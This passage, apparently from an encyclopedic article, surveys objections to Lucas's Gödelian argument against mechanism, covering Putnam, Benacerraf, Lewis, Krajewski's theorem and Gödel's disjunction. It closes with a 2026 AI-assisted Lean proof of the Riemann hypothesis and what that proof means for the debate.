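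Suppose a person has unlimited time. If some ordinal with a notation lies beyond every ordinal she could ever name, a program can count up to that ordinal and so match her. To outdo every program, she must be able to pass every ordinal below the Church–Kleene ordinal without mistaking a false notation for a genuine one. A mentalist who takes up Good's challenge has to show that a person can do this.

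Solomon Feferman later strengthened Turing's result by adding axioms stating that whatever the previous system proves is true. With these axioms, suitable choices of notation lead to proofs of every true statement of arithmetic. Someone who could always recognise the right notations could therefore, in principle, establish every arithmetical truth. Wrigley argues that crediting people with this ability has unacceptable consequences for any account of how they know arithmetic, and that there is no good reason to believe we have it. This is a strong reason to doubt the mentalist's claim, though it does not prove that a person's abilities match those of any particular program.

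Good was right that one can do without Gödel's theorem. Alexander measures the intelligence of an idealised machine by how far up the ordinals it can recognise notations. Someone who knows a machine's program can write another program that prints every notation the machine recognises. If she also knows that the machine never makes a mistake, she knows that the new program prints only genuine notations. The new program is therefore itself a notation for an ordinal larger than any the machine can recognise. Alexander leaves addition and multiplication out of the formal language to make clear that the results do not depend on Gödel's construction.

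This is close to Lucas's argument, with an ordinal in place of the Gödel sentence, and it depends on a similar condition. She must know the machine's program and also know that the machine is always right about which programs are notations. A truthful machine in Alexander's framework cannot know both things about itself, because it would then have to recognise an ordinal larger than all those it recognises. But one such machine can know both things about another and outrank it in the same way.

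## The consistency assumption and later verdicts, to 2026

In 1967 Good remarked in a parenthesis that a man will believe the Gödel sentence if he believes the system is consistent, but he did not develop the point. Later critics made consistency their main objection because, unlike Good's point about a second computer, it challenges even Lucas's claim to outdo the one machine that the mechanist has named.

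### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared in print. Let T be the formal system of the proposed machine and G its Gödel sentence. As Lucas set out the objection in 1990, it turns on the difference between two statements:

- Lucas can see that, if T is consistent, G is true.
- If T is consistent, Lucas can see that G is true.

Lucas can prove that if a formal system T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. This does not separate people from machines, since T can prove the same conditional. Lucas needs to know that the Gödel sentence itself is true, which does not follow, because T might be consistent without his knowing it.

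New Foundations, a set theory devised by the logician W. V. Quine, was the standard example because nobody in the 1960s knew whether it was consistent. A logician could write out its Gödel sentence and understand every step of Gödel's reasoning without knowing whether the sentence was true. Lucas had written that we see the truth of the sentence by "standing outside the system", but Krajewski points out that standing outside New Foundations does not reveal whether it contains a contradiction.

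### The mechanist's word

In *Satan stultified*, first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) replied that he gets the missing premise, that T is consistent, "From the mechanist himself". The mechanist claims that T is equivalent to Lucas. An inconsistent system would assert everything, and Lucas does not, so the mechanist must either say that T is consistent or withdraw his claim. Once he says that T is consistent, Lucas can deduce G.

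If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks him whether T can prove G. If he answers yes, T is inconsistent, and if he answers no, T is consistent and G is true. Lucas said in 1990 that a mechanist who cannot answer "has not done his home-work properly". The logician Hao Wang objected that this demands superhuman powers, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a system is consistent. Lucas answered that we can tell in some cases. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, had proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic.

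The reply succeeds if the mechanist has a proof that T is consistent and Lucas can follow it. If Lucas relies on the mechanist's word alone, the contest is unfair, because the mechanist proposed T as a model of Lucas before he received this information. T could also deduce G if it received the same information as a new axiom. Lucas's position is also hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same lecture, that a mathematical truth pointed out by colleagues does not depend on their testimony, since his belief that T is consistent would rest on the mechanist's testimony.

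Lucas also offered a version of the argument that needs no opponent. He supposes that he is T. He is consistent, so on this supposition T is consistent and G is true, and he can see that G is true although T cannot prove it. But he has established only that G is true *if* he is T. To contradict the supposition, he would have to establish G without relying on that supposition.

Lucas thought he could close this gap. He said he could not himself believe "T is consistent, but I cannot see that G is true", because he could deduce that G is true from the consistency of T. He allowed that someone else could say it about him. Similarly, nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I do not believe it", though it is often true of people who have not noticed the rain. The statement about T and G may likewise be true of Lucas even though he cannot assert it about himself.

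Lucas had independent reasons for thinking any model of him must be consistent. He argued that people distinguish what they accept from what they reject and change their views when they find a contradiction, as mathematicians did when they replaced naive set theory. He called belief in one's own consistency "an act of faith" and said it could not be formally proved. Krajewski agrees that a hopelessly inconsistent mind is implausible, but compares a hidden contradiction to a bug in a large program that works well in ordinary use. Naive set theory, for example, was inconsistent the whole time mathematicians trusted it.

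### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In 1967 Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, rebuilt Lucas's argument to show what it had to assume. Take a mathematician who proves only truths, and let S contain everything she can prove together with its logical consequences. S is consistent, and she can prove this by the reasoning just given. Now suppose that some machine W meets three conditions:

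- (a) She can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- (b) She can prove that everything W prints belongs to S.
- (c) W prints everything in S.

She can use (b) and the consistency of S to prove that W is consistent. Condition (a) lets her express this as a statement of arithmetic, if W's description reveals its program. W also prints that statement, by (c). W therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But everything W prints belongs to S, so S is also inconsistent, which contradicts the starting assumption.

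Lucas would give up (c) and conclude that no machine matches her. Benacerraf pointed out that Gödel's theorems show only that the three conditions cannot all hold. She could be a machine but be unable to prove (a) or (b) about that machine. Even if someone showed her a machine with her own program, she could not prove both that it was adequate for arithmetic and that she could prove everything it could. Benacerraf wrote that if she is a machine, her nature prevents her from obeying the ancient command to know herself.

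Lucas found this position empty because the mechanist tells him that he is a machine but, when asked which one, says only that it is Lucas. But a claim that something exists can have content even if nobody can identify the thing. For example, mathematicians can prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them.

His other charge was that the position is "omega-inconsistent", like claiming that some number has a property while being able to show, for each number in turn, that it does not. This would be a serious fault if Lucas could rule out each machine in turn. Lucas said he could "check up on" conditions (a) and (b) once the mechanist named a machine. But Benacerraf suggested that Lucas might be unable to check them for the one machine that matches him.

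### Lewis and "Lucas arithmetic"

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), was more sympathetic to Lucas. He thought the critics had missed "something true and important", and he expressed it as a rule of inference: from all the statements a machine prints, infer the sentence that expresses their consistency. The rule is sound because true statements never contradict one another. Lewis used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from the Peano axioms by ordinary logic and this rule.

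No machine prints exactly Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the rule would add the sentence saying that the machine is consistent. The machine would then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. Its theorems would include falsehoods, which is impossible if the Peano axioms are true. Anyone who could produce all of Lucas arithmetic would therefore not be a machine.

Lewis saw no reason to think Lucas could do so. The rule can require infinitely many premises, so some proofs in Lucas arithmetic are infinitely long and nobody can write them down. Even for finite proofs, no general method of checking always works. The checker has to determine whether a given set of statements is the entire output of a given program, and a method that could always do this could also determine whether any given program ever stops.

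In a rejoinder, also titled *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lucas (2003) answered that he did not need all of Lucas arithmetic. Mechanism is a claim about all minds, so one counterexample refutes it, and for each machine the mechanist specifies, one theorem is enough.

This reduces the number of theorems Lucas must verify, but does not make the important one easier to verify. Suppose a machine M matches him exactly and prints only theorems of Lucas arithmetic. He needs the theorem that expresses M's consistency. It belongs to Lucas arithmetic by Lewis's rule, but to verify it he must find a way to know that M's output is consistent. If he cannot, he has not ruled out M, however many other machines he has ruled out.

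### Krajewski's theorem

The general theorem that Krajewski presented in 2020 makes exact the kind of argument that Good used in 1969 to rule out a proof of Lucas's ability. It covers every systematic method of answering the mechanist, including methods that do not use Gödel sentences. Krajewski assumes four things about the contest:

1. The mechanist proposes machines equivalent to Turing machines, and their programs are available.
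2. The anti-mechanist must have an answer to every consistent machine.
3. His answer is a statement of arithmetic that the machine does not prove. It need not be true.
4. A fixed, effective method determines the answer from the machine's program.

Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and let F(n) be the answer to machine Mₙ. By the fourth condition, a program can compute F wherever it gives an answer. F may also give answers to some inconsistent machines. Let A be the set of all the answers that F gives. The theorem is that A is inconsistent. The proof goes as follows:

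1. Suppose that A is consistent.
2. A program can compute F, so a program can list A. This program is one of the machines, say Mₖ, and it proves exactly the statements in A.
3. Since A is consistent, Mₖ is a consistent machine, so the anti-mechanist must have an answer to it, F(k).
4. By the third condition, Mₖ does not prove F(k), so F(k) is not in A.
5. But F(k) is one of the answers, so it is in A. This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent.

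An inconsistent machine proves its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false, so anyone who answers the machine with that sentence asserts a falsehood.

The obvious remedy is to answer only consistent machines, but no effective method can do this without missing some of them. If one could, its answers would be the Gödel sentences of all the consistent machines. These are all true, so the set of answers would be consistent, which contradicts the theorem. A person who always answered consistent machines and never answered inconsistent ones would therefore have an ability that no program has. Lucas set out to prove that people have such an ability, so he cannot assume it. For the same reason, Krajewski says, Lucas cannot require the mechanist to propose only consistent machines. Giving up the fourth condition is circular too, because it assumes that the anti-mechanist's method is not mechanical.

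The machine Mₖ corresponds to the machine that Good thought someone could design from Lucas's proof. Krajewski avoids the weak step from a proof to a method by assuming an effective method from the start, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which assumption to deny. Lucas denied it in 1990, when he said that his style of arguing could not be completely specified. The theorem does not refute that claim, but it shows that the claim needs support from something other than Gödel's construction, which is effective.

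Krajewski overstates the result when he says that a consistent person becomes inconsistent on deciding to adopt such a method. The contradiction lies in the full set of answers the method would give, so someone who has answered only three machines may have said nothing false. Krajewski is more careful about the main question, and grants that anti-mechanists may be right even though they cannot prove it this way.

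The physicist Roger Penrose, who revived Lucas's argument in 1989, hoped to avoid such difficulties by answering only sound machines, those that print nothing false. Krajewski shows that this does not help, because replacing "consistent" with "sound" throughout the proof leads to the conclusion that at least one of the method's answers is false.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, first published in 1995. He held that the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within mathematics, or that there are mathematical problems no human proof can solve, or both.

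The reasoning assumes that people prove only truths. If no machine lists exactly what people can prove in arithmetic, the first alternative holds. If some machine does, that machine is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but people cannot prove it. This unsolvable problem can be written as a claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions.

Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical problem is beyond it, but he did not think his theorem proved either. According to Krajewski, he told Wang in 1972 that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and "even be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. Krajewski imagines such a machine as a robot called Luke, which evolved over many generations of robots and has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Lucas could not establish that Luke is consistent,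 nor could Luke establish that Lucas is.

In work published in 2016 and 2018, the logician Peter Koellner examined these claims using epistemic arithmetic, which adds to ordinary arithmetic a symbol for what people can know and axioms governing that symbol. According to Krajewski, Koellner showed that a natural system of this kind proves Gödel's disjunction, while exact counterparts of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail in it. This result supports Gödel's caution, though only for an idealised notion of knowledge that may not fit actual mathematicians.

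Penrose's later argument brings the difficulty back to consistency. He derived a contradiction from the assumptions that we know we are a particular machine and that we know we are sound, and he blamed the first. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the second leads to a contradiction by itself. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Gödel's technique gives a sentence K that is true if and only if we cannot know K.
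2. If we could know K, we could know that we know it, and we could also know that we do not. Our knowledge would be inconsistent.
3. So if our knowledge is consistent, we cannot know K, and K is true.
4. If we could prove that our knowledge is consistent, we could prove K and so know it, which contradicts step 3.

Here "know" must include everything we can prove and whatever follows from what we know, and we must be able to know that we know. Krajewski also doubts whether any formula captures what people mean by calling themselves consistent. Lucas can reply that he claims only ordinary knowledge, which requires only good reasons and might conceivably turn out to be mistaken. But a computer could also treat its own consistency as a well-supported assumption, so this kind of knowledge gives Lucas no advantage he can prove.

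### "Not yet been done"

In 1967 Good knew of only one reason to doubt that creative thought could be mechanised, "the weak one that it has not yet been done". He had named two statements as possibly true but unprovable. One was Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles proved in the 1990s, and the other was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might combine, and he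 credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

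Good's weak reason is now even weaker. A machine contributed a decisive idea to a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years, although it did not work alone, since Alpöge took part in the search. The proof also shows that the Riemann hypothesis can be proved, but not whether it can be proved in Peano arithmetic, Good's starting system.

None of this refutes Lucas, who said in his reply to Lewis that some machine could copy everything he actually did. His argument requires only that each machine fail at one thing, and a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove if it is consistent. Machine proofs, however many there are, do not show that a single machine can do everything a person can. The long absence of such proofs was never evidence for his argument either, because the argument would still apply to a machine that had proved every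 famous conjecture.

Lean's logic also has a Gödel sentence, and a mathematician who asserts it needs a reason to believe that the logic is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the guarantee holds only "relative to set theory". A mathematician who trusts set theory can rely on this guarantee, and a program with the axioms of set theory can carry out the same proof.
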